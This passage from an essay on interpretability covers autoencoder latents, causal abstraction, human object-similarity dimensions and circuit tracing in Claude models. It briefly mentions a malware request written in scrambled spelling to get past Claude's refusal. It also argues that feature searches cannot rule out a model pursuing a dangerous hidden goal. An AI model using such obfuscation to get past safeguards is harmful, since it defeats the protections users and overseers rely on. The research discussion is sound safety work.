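Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Agreement was lower among Top-K autoencoders than among ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported more than 90% agreement for the ReLU type, using smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

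But as we saw with curves, two runs can divide the same space differently. Suppose a network uses a plane, such as the one containing the circle of weekdays. One autoencoder might cover it with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5, so they share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's standard, even though they cover the same plane.

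Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that in artificial data, different runs can recover the correct low-dimensional space but divide it into different latents. In real models, they estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

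This is a good reply to the strongest reading of Paulo and Belrose's result, which is that latents are arbitrary. It also means that when a feature has several dimensions, the stable variable to recover may be the whole subspace, and an individual latent may be only one of many ways to describe part of it.

### Latents in untrained networks

Latents often seem real because we can describe what activates them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this is good evidence that they are real. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens would activate them.

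In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They did little better than chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A network with random weights still preserves many differences between tokens, and an autoencoder can turn these into latents that are easy to describe.

The latents did differ in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

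S = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the latent's activation that falls on each token. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, it generally stayed lower and didn't increase in this way.

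The result therefore means that the descriptions are not good evidence of learned computation, but it does not show that trained networks lack such features. Random networks serve as a control here, as random labels do for probes. A researcher who reports a high score also needs to report the method's score on a random network.

### Each autoencoder has its blind spots

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the design of an autoencoder also limits what it can find. A latent with a ReLU can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K most active latents for each input, so whether one latent is active depends on the others, which allows more complicated boundaries. But this design suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, and some features may need one while the circle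 of weekdays needs two.

In tests ranging from artificial data to activations from real models, autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues designed a new autoencoder, SpaDE, to allow for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed. The block-sparse featurizers described earlier are also meant to find features with several dimensions, though they too assume a particular structure.

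In the test of recovery, ten runs of the same design may agree because they share an assumption, so agreement between different designs is better evidence that a feature is real. If one design fails to find a feature, that isn't good evidence that the network lacks it.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

To explain a computation, we usually need several variables that affect one another in the right way. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network and an algorithm match in this sense. It uses a map τ to translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and a map ω to translate interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

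τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω translates. In other words, we can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm, and we should end up in the same place.

In one task, a network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An algorithm could check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. In a simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network does this with four hidden units. With each shape coded as 0 or 1, the units for the first pair are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and those for the second pair are ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). If the shapes in a pair match, both of its units are 0. If they don't, one of the units is 1. The network adds up each pair's units and outputs the absolute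 difference between the two sums, where 0 means "yes".

| Input | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with the source's first pair | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The network originally outputs "no" for both inputs. If the first two units together encode whether the first pair matches, the algorithm predicts that swapping them will produce "yes", because neither pair will then match. The network does output "yes", confirming a prediction that the two original answers couldn't test.

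In 2024, Atticus Geiger and others couldn't match this algorithm to groups of units in a network trained on the task, but they succeeded after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The variables were patterns over many units, as Smolensky expected, but they represented an ordinary concept, "these two match."

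Causal abstraction also makes it easier to test whether a network merely implements a symbolic program, which Smolensky called a genuine defeat. We can look for maps that satisfy the equation above, but the answer depends on which maps we allow.

In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark of methods for finding an algorithm's variables, distributed alignment search did best, and the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than single units. The comparison favours distributed alignment search because it is trained on the variable that researchers have specified, while an autoencoder is trained without it. Still, the result suggests that we shouldn't expect a latent to be the variable an algorithm uses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components brought substantial improvements in a competition based on the benchmark. Such methods can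 find variables that a rotation misses, but they can also make it easier to get a match when the variable isn't there.

### Any algorithm, any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who studied parasite features, shows how serious this problem can become. It proves that if we allow any reversible map, we can match essentially any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs give different vectors at every layer, that some vector at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

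Roughly, the proof works because the activation vector identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map can output a vector that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's computation then happens in the map instead of the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, swapping this variable produced the predicted name 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights. The researchers also matched the algorithm to trained models with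 31 million and 70 million weights that had failed to learn the task. In a small untrained network for the matching-pairs task, the swaps worked more than 80% of the time.

Success on the name task fell sharply when the researchers tested a map on names outside its training data, so the maps weren't learning a general method. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

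Philosophers had discussed a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can freely translate a physical system's states into a program's states, the system far too easily counts as running the program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Causal abstraction expresses this requirement formally, but Sutter and colleagues' result shows that even this isn't enough when the translation is unrestricted. Unrestricted translation would also make it trivial to refute Smolensky, since a network could count as implementing a symbolic program whatever it did internally.

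### Which maps should count?

One option is to allow only linear maps, since the next layer can read linear variables in one step. Some evidence also supports this choice. As the 410-million-weight Pythia model learned the name task, the success of linear maps roughly tracked the model's performance, while a complicated non-linear map worked almost perfectly from the start.

But linear maps can be both too narrow and too permissive. Some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, using a vector's direction for a symbol and its length for the symbol's position, which a linear map would miss. *Parasite Features* proves that linear maps can also link two unrelated directions when the inputs are sufficiently well separated, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. So linearity is a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable.

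Geiger and colleagues accept that even a complicated map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the network. But they don't think every such map explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs, and perhaps after further training.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs of shapes. The circuit stores whether the first pair matches, but works out the final answer directly from all four shapes, without checking the second pair separately. We can still calculate whether the second pair matches, because it does exactly when the stored value and the final answer are both "yes" or both "no". With the right map, the circuit therefore counts as implementing the step-by-step algorithm. But to change one of the algorithm's variables, we may have to rewire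 the circuit, not just set one part to a new value, so we have little reason to expect the supposed variable to work with new kinds of shapes.

A genuine variable should be more useful for predicting a model's behavior. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others on a model that has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers. Researchers can use linear maps to find the relevant variables, then give the model a price in another currency, such as Turkish lira. Checking whether the variables still take the right values helps them predict whether the model will answer correctly.

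Prediction on new inputs is probably the best single restriction, because it limits what a map can achieve by memorizing. It still needs support from other tests, since the parasite features also worked on held-out examples and only the ablation and the plot of the two directions revealed the problem. A convincing match should therefore extend to different kinds of input, fail when the network is untrained, and involve variables whose removal harms performance on the task. These requirements apply to non-linear maps as well as linear ones.

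### Scoring the evidence

The table rates how much each kind of evidence can contribute to each test when researchers gather it well. The ratings are judgements based on the results above.

| Evidence | Information | Control | Use | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probe with a control task | strong | none | none | none |
| Clear description of a latent | some | none | none | none |
| Same latent in several runs | some | none | none | strong for one design |
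| Steering | none | strong | weak | none |
| Ablation with specific damage | weak | some | strong | none |
| Swap with a map trained on the answers | strong | strong | weak | none |
| Swap with a variable found without using the answers | strong | strong | some | none |
| Tracing how later layers transform the variable | strong | some | strong | none |

No row in the table is strong in every column, so the best cases combine several kinds of evidence. The studies of modular addition and of the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku both combined ablation with an account of how later layers transform the variables. Several kinds of analysis also recovered the character count, although one team did all of them. The subconceptual features in both studies have a good claim to be mechanistically real.

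The evidence for most latents is much weaker. Researchers usually have a description of what activates them, and perhaps a steering result, but haven't traced what later layers do with them. A feature may also pass every test only when treated as a subspace. It is then real even though no single dictionary latent corresponds to it.

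## Are such features psychologically real?

A network can use a feature that plays no part in human thought, so a feature can be mechanistically real without being psychologically real. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a set of features predicts people's judgements, that people's minds or brains use those features when they judge, and that a network's own features match the ones people use. Suppose people often group a strawberry with a fire engine, and a model with a feature for redness predicts this. People might group them for another reason, such as having seen both in children's picture books, and a vision network that makes the same choice might rely on shininess.

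Smolensky was cautious about this in 1988, when he wrote that the connectionist approach was "quite difficult to put into detailed contact with" the methods of experimental psychology. His third method for choosing features, calibrating them to human data, would connect the two. Psychologists have since collected enough data to do this calibration on a large scale.

### Choosing the odd one out

In a 2020 study, Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects from a collection of 1,854 and asked which was least like the other two. The researchers derived 49 dimensions of object meaning from 1.46 million choices. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset of about 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, which yields 66 dimensions. Even this dataset covers only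 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

The method gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and allows no negative ones. To find the similarity s of two objects, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. For objects i, j and k, the probability that someone pairs i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

p = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ) + e^(sᵢₖ) + e^(sⱼₖ)).

Training adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most entries towards zero. As an invented example, take two dimensions, food and red. A strawberry has the values (2, 1), a banana (1, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1):

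| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry, banana | 2 | fire engine | 67% |
| strawberry, fire engine | 1 | banana | 24% |
| banana, fire engine | 0 | strawberry | 9% |

As with multidimensional scaling, rotating all the points together changes none of these results. But the ban on negative values rules out some rotations. For example, a 45-degree rotation would turn the fire engine's values into (−0.71, 0.71). The penalty also favours descriptions with many zeros, so the directions depend on assumptions much like those behind sparse autoencoders. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) argue that these assumptions are psychologically plausible because a few properties are usually enough to characterize a real object.

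The 66 dimensions correctly predict 64.1% of the human choices that the researchers kept out of training, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People disagree about many sets of three, so even a perfect model would get only about 67.2% right. Du and colleagues describe the result as 95.4% of the best possible accuracy. If we count only the improvement over guessing, the figure is (64.1 − 33.3) / (67.2 − 33.3), or about 91%.

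### Can a dimension with a name be subconceptual?

Most of the dimensions have familiar names, such as "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "tubular". Du and colleagues judged that a single label clearly explains 62 of the 66. The dimensions are shared ingredients in Smolensky's sense, since many objects are red or tubular, but most are also ordinary concepts, like the pieces of the Einstein latent.

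A dimension can have a name and still be subconceptual, because what matters is whether people consciously use it for the task. Someone who rejects the fire engine could easily explain that the other two are food, so "food-related" is probably conceptual here. The same person doesn't consciously check a list of properties to recognize a strawberry on a plate, so redness may be subconceptual in that case. The odd-one-out task can't distinguish conscious from unconscious use of a dimension. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the 2020 study, notes that the task doesn't force people to describe dimensions in words, but they could still do so silently.

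Some dimensions of materials are better candidates. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the same approach to 600 photographs of materials and derives 36 dimensions from more than 1.8 million judgements. One is "repetitive". People can understand this label, but few would think about repetition when deciding whether a tabletop is wood or stone.

The method may also miss dimensions that are harder to name. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, reanalysed the 66 dimensions and found that many are correlated. When they replaced these with uncorrelated ones, the variation along each successive dimension declined gradually, without a cutoff. They expect that a method that allows negative values and doesn't favour zeros would find structure well beyond 66 dimensions. In brain scans of three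 people viewing 8,640 pictures, they found about a thousand dimensions of reliable activity in visual areas.

Du and colleagues found that predictions stop improving at around 60 dimensions. This doesn't rule out finer features, because three objects chosen at random usually differ in obvious ways. Predicting how someone compares three breeds of terrier might require dimensions that hardly ever matter in this test. Smolensky's finer features could be among them, but we don't need to assume so to explain the existing choices.

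### Language models take the same test

Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Gemini received the photographs, while GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects. The researchers then derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices, as they had for people:

| Source of the choices | Accuracy of predictions | Best possible accuracy | Share of possible improvement over guessing |
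|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% |

These figures show that the dimensions leave out more of what determines the models' choices than of what determines people's. They don't measure agreement between models and people, because each row concerns a system's own choices.

Du and colleagues compared the systems directly by matching dimensions by their values across the objects. They found that 42 of Gemini's 66 dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. They describe such correlations as strong, but two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, so dimensions matched at this threshold can still differ greatly.

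Neither model had a counterpart to the human dimensions for red, white and black. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for vegetables and fruits, and for livestock and wild animals, whereas people tended to combine each pair. GPT-3.5 may lack colour dimensions because the descriptions it received defined each kind of object without saying what the one in the photograph looked like. That explanation doesn't apply to Gemini, which received the photographs.

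All these dimensions come from the models' answers, because Du and colleagues had no access to the activations of either model. For two open models, they compared the similarities implied by each model's answers with the similarities between its internal vectors. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also processes images. Qwen2-VL's answers matched people's judgements better than its vectors did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. They took vectors from only one layer of each model, so other layers might match better. But the results show that human-like answers are weak evidence for human-like features inside the network.

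### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner and colleagues took activation vectors from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, for 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. For any three photographs, they counted the two with the most similar vectors as a pair and the third as the network's choice of odd one out. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices, and 68 from their own analysis of the human data.

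The network's similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. Some individual dimensions matched better, with correlations of up to 0.80. The labels also seemed right when the researchers examined the network's dimensions one at a time. For example, when they generated pictures that gave a dimension a high value, the pictures generally fitted its label.

The differences appeared only in a search for photographs that scored high on a human dimension and low on its counterpart in the network, or the reverse. Some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. Its "string" dimension also included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. As with the latents for first letters, a familiar label fit well enough to hide what the network was responding to.

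Mahner and colleagues then removed each dimension in turn from their descriptions of the objects to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network chose the same object, but their choices depended on different dimensions. People's choices depended mainly on meaning, and the network's more on appearance. The same choices can therefore fit quite different explanations, so matching choices don't establish a shared mechanism, and neither do similar distances between objects. The result doesn't prove which features people used, because the researchers removed dimensions from a statistical description, not from anyone's mind.

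People relied more on appearance than the language models did in one study, and more on meaning than the vision network did in the other. These findings can both be true, since a model trained mainly on text and a classifier trained on pictures are likely to differ from people in opposite directions. An older study also suggests that training matters. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched human judgements, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect.

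The networks in that study represented food and animals well but did worse on royal and sports-related objects. A linear transformation fitted to one set of human judgements substantially improved the match on two other sets. This suggests that the networks already had much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do. So a poor match between distances doesn't show that a network lacks the human dimensions.

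### Matches with the brain

Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects as similar if the objects produce similar activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Activity in this region explained the judgements better than activity in early visual areas did.

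Du and colleagues tested whether their sparse dimensions predict brain activity in people looking at photographs of natural scenes. When they predicted the response at each point in the brain separately, Gemini's dimensions did nearly as well as the human ones, and GPT-3.5's did about 90% as well. When they compared patterns of similarity instead, the figures fell to about 85% for Gemini and 60% for GPT-3.5. The gap between models and people therefore depends considerably on the method of comparison.

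*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also reports a close match between language models and the brain. The representations it studied converged on a structure largely independent of context. This is some evidence against Smolensky's expectation that the pattern for coffee changes with its container, although the overall structure could remain stable despite smaller changes of that kind.

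None of these brain comparisons tests whether the brain uses the dimensions. An accurate prediction, like an accurate probe, may depend on a variable that only correlates with the one the brain uses. To find out, we would need to intervene on the brain.

### A duck with four legs

Experimenters can't remove a chosen feature from a person's brain, but damage from disease sometimes provides evidence of how concepts are organized. Semantic dementia gradually destroys tissue towards the front of the temporal lobes. Patients lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean, though they can still speak fluently and often remember recent events. They usually lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. A patient may first call a swan a "bird" and later just an "animal", or draw a duck with four legs.

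Timothy Rogers and colleagues modelled this decline in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (2004). Their network linked the appearance of objects to their names and descriptions through a layer of hidden units, to which the researchers assigned no meanings. After training, similar things produced similar patterns in the hidden units. As the researchers removed more connections, the network made errors much like those of the patients.

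This happens because the patterns overlap. Damage slightly shifts the pattern for "duck", and the patterns around it belong to other birds and animals. The network still outputs that a duck can move, because this is true of all its neighbours, but no longer that it quacks. With more damage, the pattern can drift towards those of the many four-legged animals, and the network then outputs that a duck has four legs. If a patient's knowledge were a list of separate facts, damage might remove some of them, but there would be no reason for it to add a false one.

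Symbolic theories could also explain the drawings if the patient has lost the facts about ducks and falls back on a general rule that animals have four legs. The drawings still support a code in which related concepts share resources, but they reveal little about what the shared features are. The disease affects whole regions instead of single features, and the modellers chose the properties that the network had to learn. Many different sets of hidden features could produce the same gradual decline.

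### Does the mind need subconcepts?

In *Is the connectionist notion of subconcepts flawed?*, Roy (2010) accepts that the brain may use distributed representations but rejects Smolensky's intermediate level. He argues that a pattern over neurons is enough to represent a concept, so a layer of meaningful subconcepts is redundant. He also argues that subconcepts are inconsistent with several principles of human learning.

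The redundancy argument is convincing if the only question is how the brain stores a concept. But Smolensky introduced the subconceptual level to explain what a system does with its patterns, and a useful explanation doesn't require an extra physical layer. For example, the ten directions in the modular addition network are made up entirely of its hidden units' activity, yet they explain its answers much better than a list of activations would. Roy's argument still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that human concepts have a similarly useful description.

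Hinton's family-tree network learned features such as generation at the same time as it learned facts about individual people. In principle, this answers a serious objection to subconcepts in human learning, that children would have to master properties they have no words for before they could learn about dogs. But the network's behavior isn't evidence that children learn in the same way.

### Why people wouldn't notice them

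People may use subconceptual features without noticing them. Smolensky explained this with hypothesis (17), which holds that the contents of consciousness reflect only the large-scale structure of activity. According to this hypothesis, an activity pattern can contribute to conscious experience only if it extends over a large part of the network and remains stable for a relatively long time. He proposed this only as a necessary condition, so a large and stable pattern could still be unconscious.

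The condition about size fits (8b), since conscious concepts are patterns over many units, and the activity of a single unit is too small to notice. The condition about stability fits his account of how novices become experts. The pattern for a rule has to last while a novice follows it. An expert can respond without any pattern lasting long, and so without being aware of a rule.

If (17) is correct, the fact that people can't report a feature is no evidence that they don't use it. But this makes the features harder to confirm, because researchers can't just ask people about them. They need indirect evidence from errors, response times or brain activity, and several theories will often explain that evidence equally well.

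### What Claude can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models between information a model can report and information it uses automatically. They compared their results with global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once.

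Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activity that tends to make the model say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary are then

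scores = W J h,

where h is the activation vector and W is the matrix that normally turns the final layer into predictions. This gives every token its own direction. The "J-space" consists of the vectors that researchers can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" had a high score just before the model answered "Soccer". Replacing its direction with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". To test whether the rest of the activation vector could have the same effect, they split each of several concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside contained 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder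 did so 5% of the time, with both changes scaled to the same size.

The J-space also affects reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a larger set of questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

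Counting characters shows the contrast with automatic processing most clearly. When Claude was only continuing a passage with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared among the lens's top results, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how many characters the line contained, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a character count without having it in a reportable form, and it produces that form when asked.

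This looks much like Smolensky's distinction between intuition and conscious rule-following, with both running on a single network. But the study doesn't directly test (17), because Smolensky's size condition concerns how far a pattern extends, whereas the 10% figure measures how much of the variation a pattern accounts for. A pattern can contribute little to the activation vector and still extend across every unit.

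The evidence about stability is also indirect. When the researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the lens's top result across a range of layers, which resembles a stable pattern. But they chose the directions for their effect on words, not for how long they stayed active, so we don't know whether stability makes information reportable.

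The study provides even less evidence about human minds. It contains no recordings from people, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the information they call accessible involves subjective experience. They also note that the brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that circulate between regions, while the sharing they observed happens in a single pass through the model's layers. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was still changing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that some of the later findings came partly in response to their questions.

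The lens also limits what counts as reportable. Each of its directions corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary, so it tends to miss thoughts that take several words to express, and the reportable information it finds was bound to match mostly familiar words. Even if Claude could report a feature finer than any word, this method would probably not find it, so the results don't show whether only whole concepts are accessible, in Claude or in people.

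## What do explanations at this level give interpretability research?

We already have an exact account of every language model, namely its weights and the arithmetic that combines them. Millière and Buckner point out that we could write this as one giant mathematical function, but that the function would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation. An explanation in terms of features should be more practical, helping a researcher predict what a model will do, change its behaviour, detect things its answers don't reveal, and describe the findings to other people. How far we can trust it for these purposes depends partly on how much of the model it covers.

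### Running a network on its explanation

The replacement test measures coverage directly. Researchers replace a network's own vectors with the ones an autoencoder rebuilds from its latents, then measure how much worse the network's predictions become. If the latents captured everything the network uses, the predictions would stay the same. This tests whether a description is complete and precise, in the terms of Smolensky's hypothesis (8c).

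Researchers often report the result as

share kept = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original),

where each L is the model's loss: with the layer removed, with the rebuilt vectors, and with the original ones. The 94.5% for the largest dictionary in the one-layer transformer is a figure of this kind. Such percentages can sound better than they are. If the three losses were 7.0, 2.2 and 2.0, the share kept would be 4.8 / 5, or 96%. But loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a difference of 0.2 could separate a new model from a much weaker one.

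In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The missing part also matters more than random noise would. Researchers can test this by comparing a rebuilt vector with the original vector plus a random error of the same size. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that rebuilt vectors disturbed a model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did, and Claflin measured a ratio of about 3 in OpenLLaMA-3B. The ratio fell to 2.1 when Claflin added a second component, like the one described earlier, to the finished autoencoder. Autoencoders therefore leave out information that the model uses, although some of it is predictable from their existing latents.

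### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in a network without showing how the network computed them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced part of the computation itself. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers, the layers that apply an activation function to each unit. Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

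ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the latents at the first three layers and each W contains their directions for layer 3.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. In a small 18-layer model with a dictionary of 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The test is also demanding because an error in one layer affects the inputs to the next. As a rough illustration, if each of the 17 MLP layers in the test had an independent 96% chance of leaving the answer intact, the final answer would be unchanged about half the time.

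To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which tokens each attention head takes information from. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the researchers have put back everything it left out.

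Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how tokens, latents and error nodes contribute to one another and to the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions add up as they do between units. One latent's contribution to another is the first latent's activation times the total weight of the paths between them.

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one representative graph, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens through latents alone. A more lenient score, which also counts partly explained paths, was 80%. In some cases, error nodes prevent nearly all tracing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the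 refusal.

The graphs also don't show why attention heads move information. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" appears again, a model will usually predict "Sally". The graph shows a contribution from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that is active after "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

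In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to many kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for using the method on popular open models, so outsiders can check how often it works.

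### Is a network nothing but features?

Larger dictionaries might eventually fill these gaps, but only if the strong feature hypothesis is true. This is the view that a network's computation consists entirely of features and their interactions, where each feature has its own direction and a meaning that people can understand in isolation. There is good evidence for the weaker hypothesis that networks encode many of their variables as directions, but even thousands of clear examples wouldn't establish the stronger one.

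A variable can be real without having a meaning of its own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a simple counter to track the repetitions, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might see no pattern, because the variable makes sense only as part of the procedure.

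A system may also know something without having a variable for it. A chess program could store the rule for how knights move and look it up. But something has to apply the rule, and if applying each rule required another stored rule, the chain would never end. At some point the system must respond correctly without looking up a rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

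AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another after a very deep search, some variable must record the ranking, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that nobody has found such a search inside a language model, and that an unexplained part of a computation may consist of features researchers haven't found yet. The replacement tests can't settle this, because an error may come from a dictionary that is too small, from poor training, or from computation that doesn't consist of features. Enlarging the dictionary has given the reply limited support. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries covered more of the computation, with diminishing returns, but did slightly worse in tests of whether interventions had the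 same effects in the replacement model as in the original.

The question matters for safety because some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. Even a very long list could miss a danger, because a model might pursue a goal that no single feature represents. Bacteria, for example, behave in ways that help them reproduce, although nothing in them represents reproduction as a goal. A search through features can find something dangerous, but it can't show that a model is free of danger unless the strong hypothesis is true, and we have no good reason to rely on that hypothesis.

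### Predicting what an intervention will do

An incomplete explanation can still be right about the part it covers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The attribution graph suggested that the model had first identified Texas, although a more direct path from "Dallas" also contributed. If the Texas step was real, replacing it should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

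Explanations at this level can identify steps in a model's computation that its output wouldn't reveal. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", one language model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When researchers suppressed these latents there and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

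This is good evidence that the model had prepared for the rhyme. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

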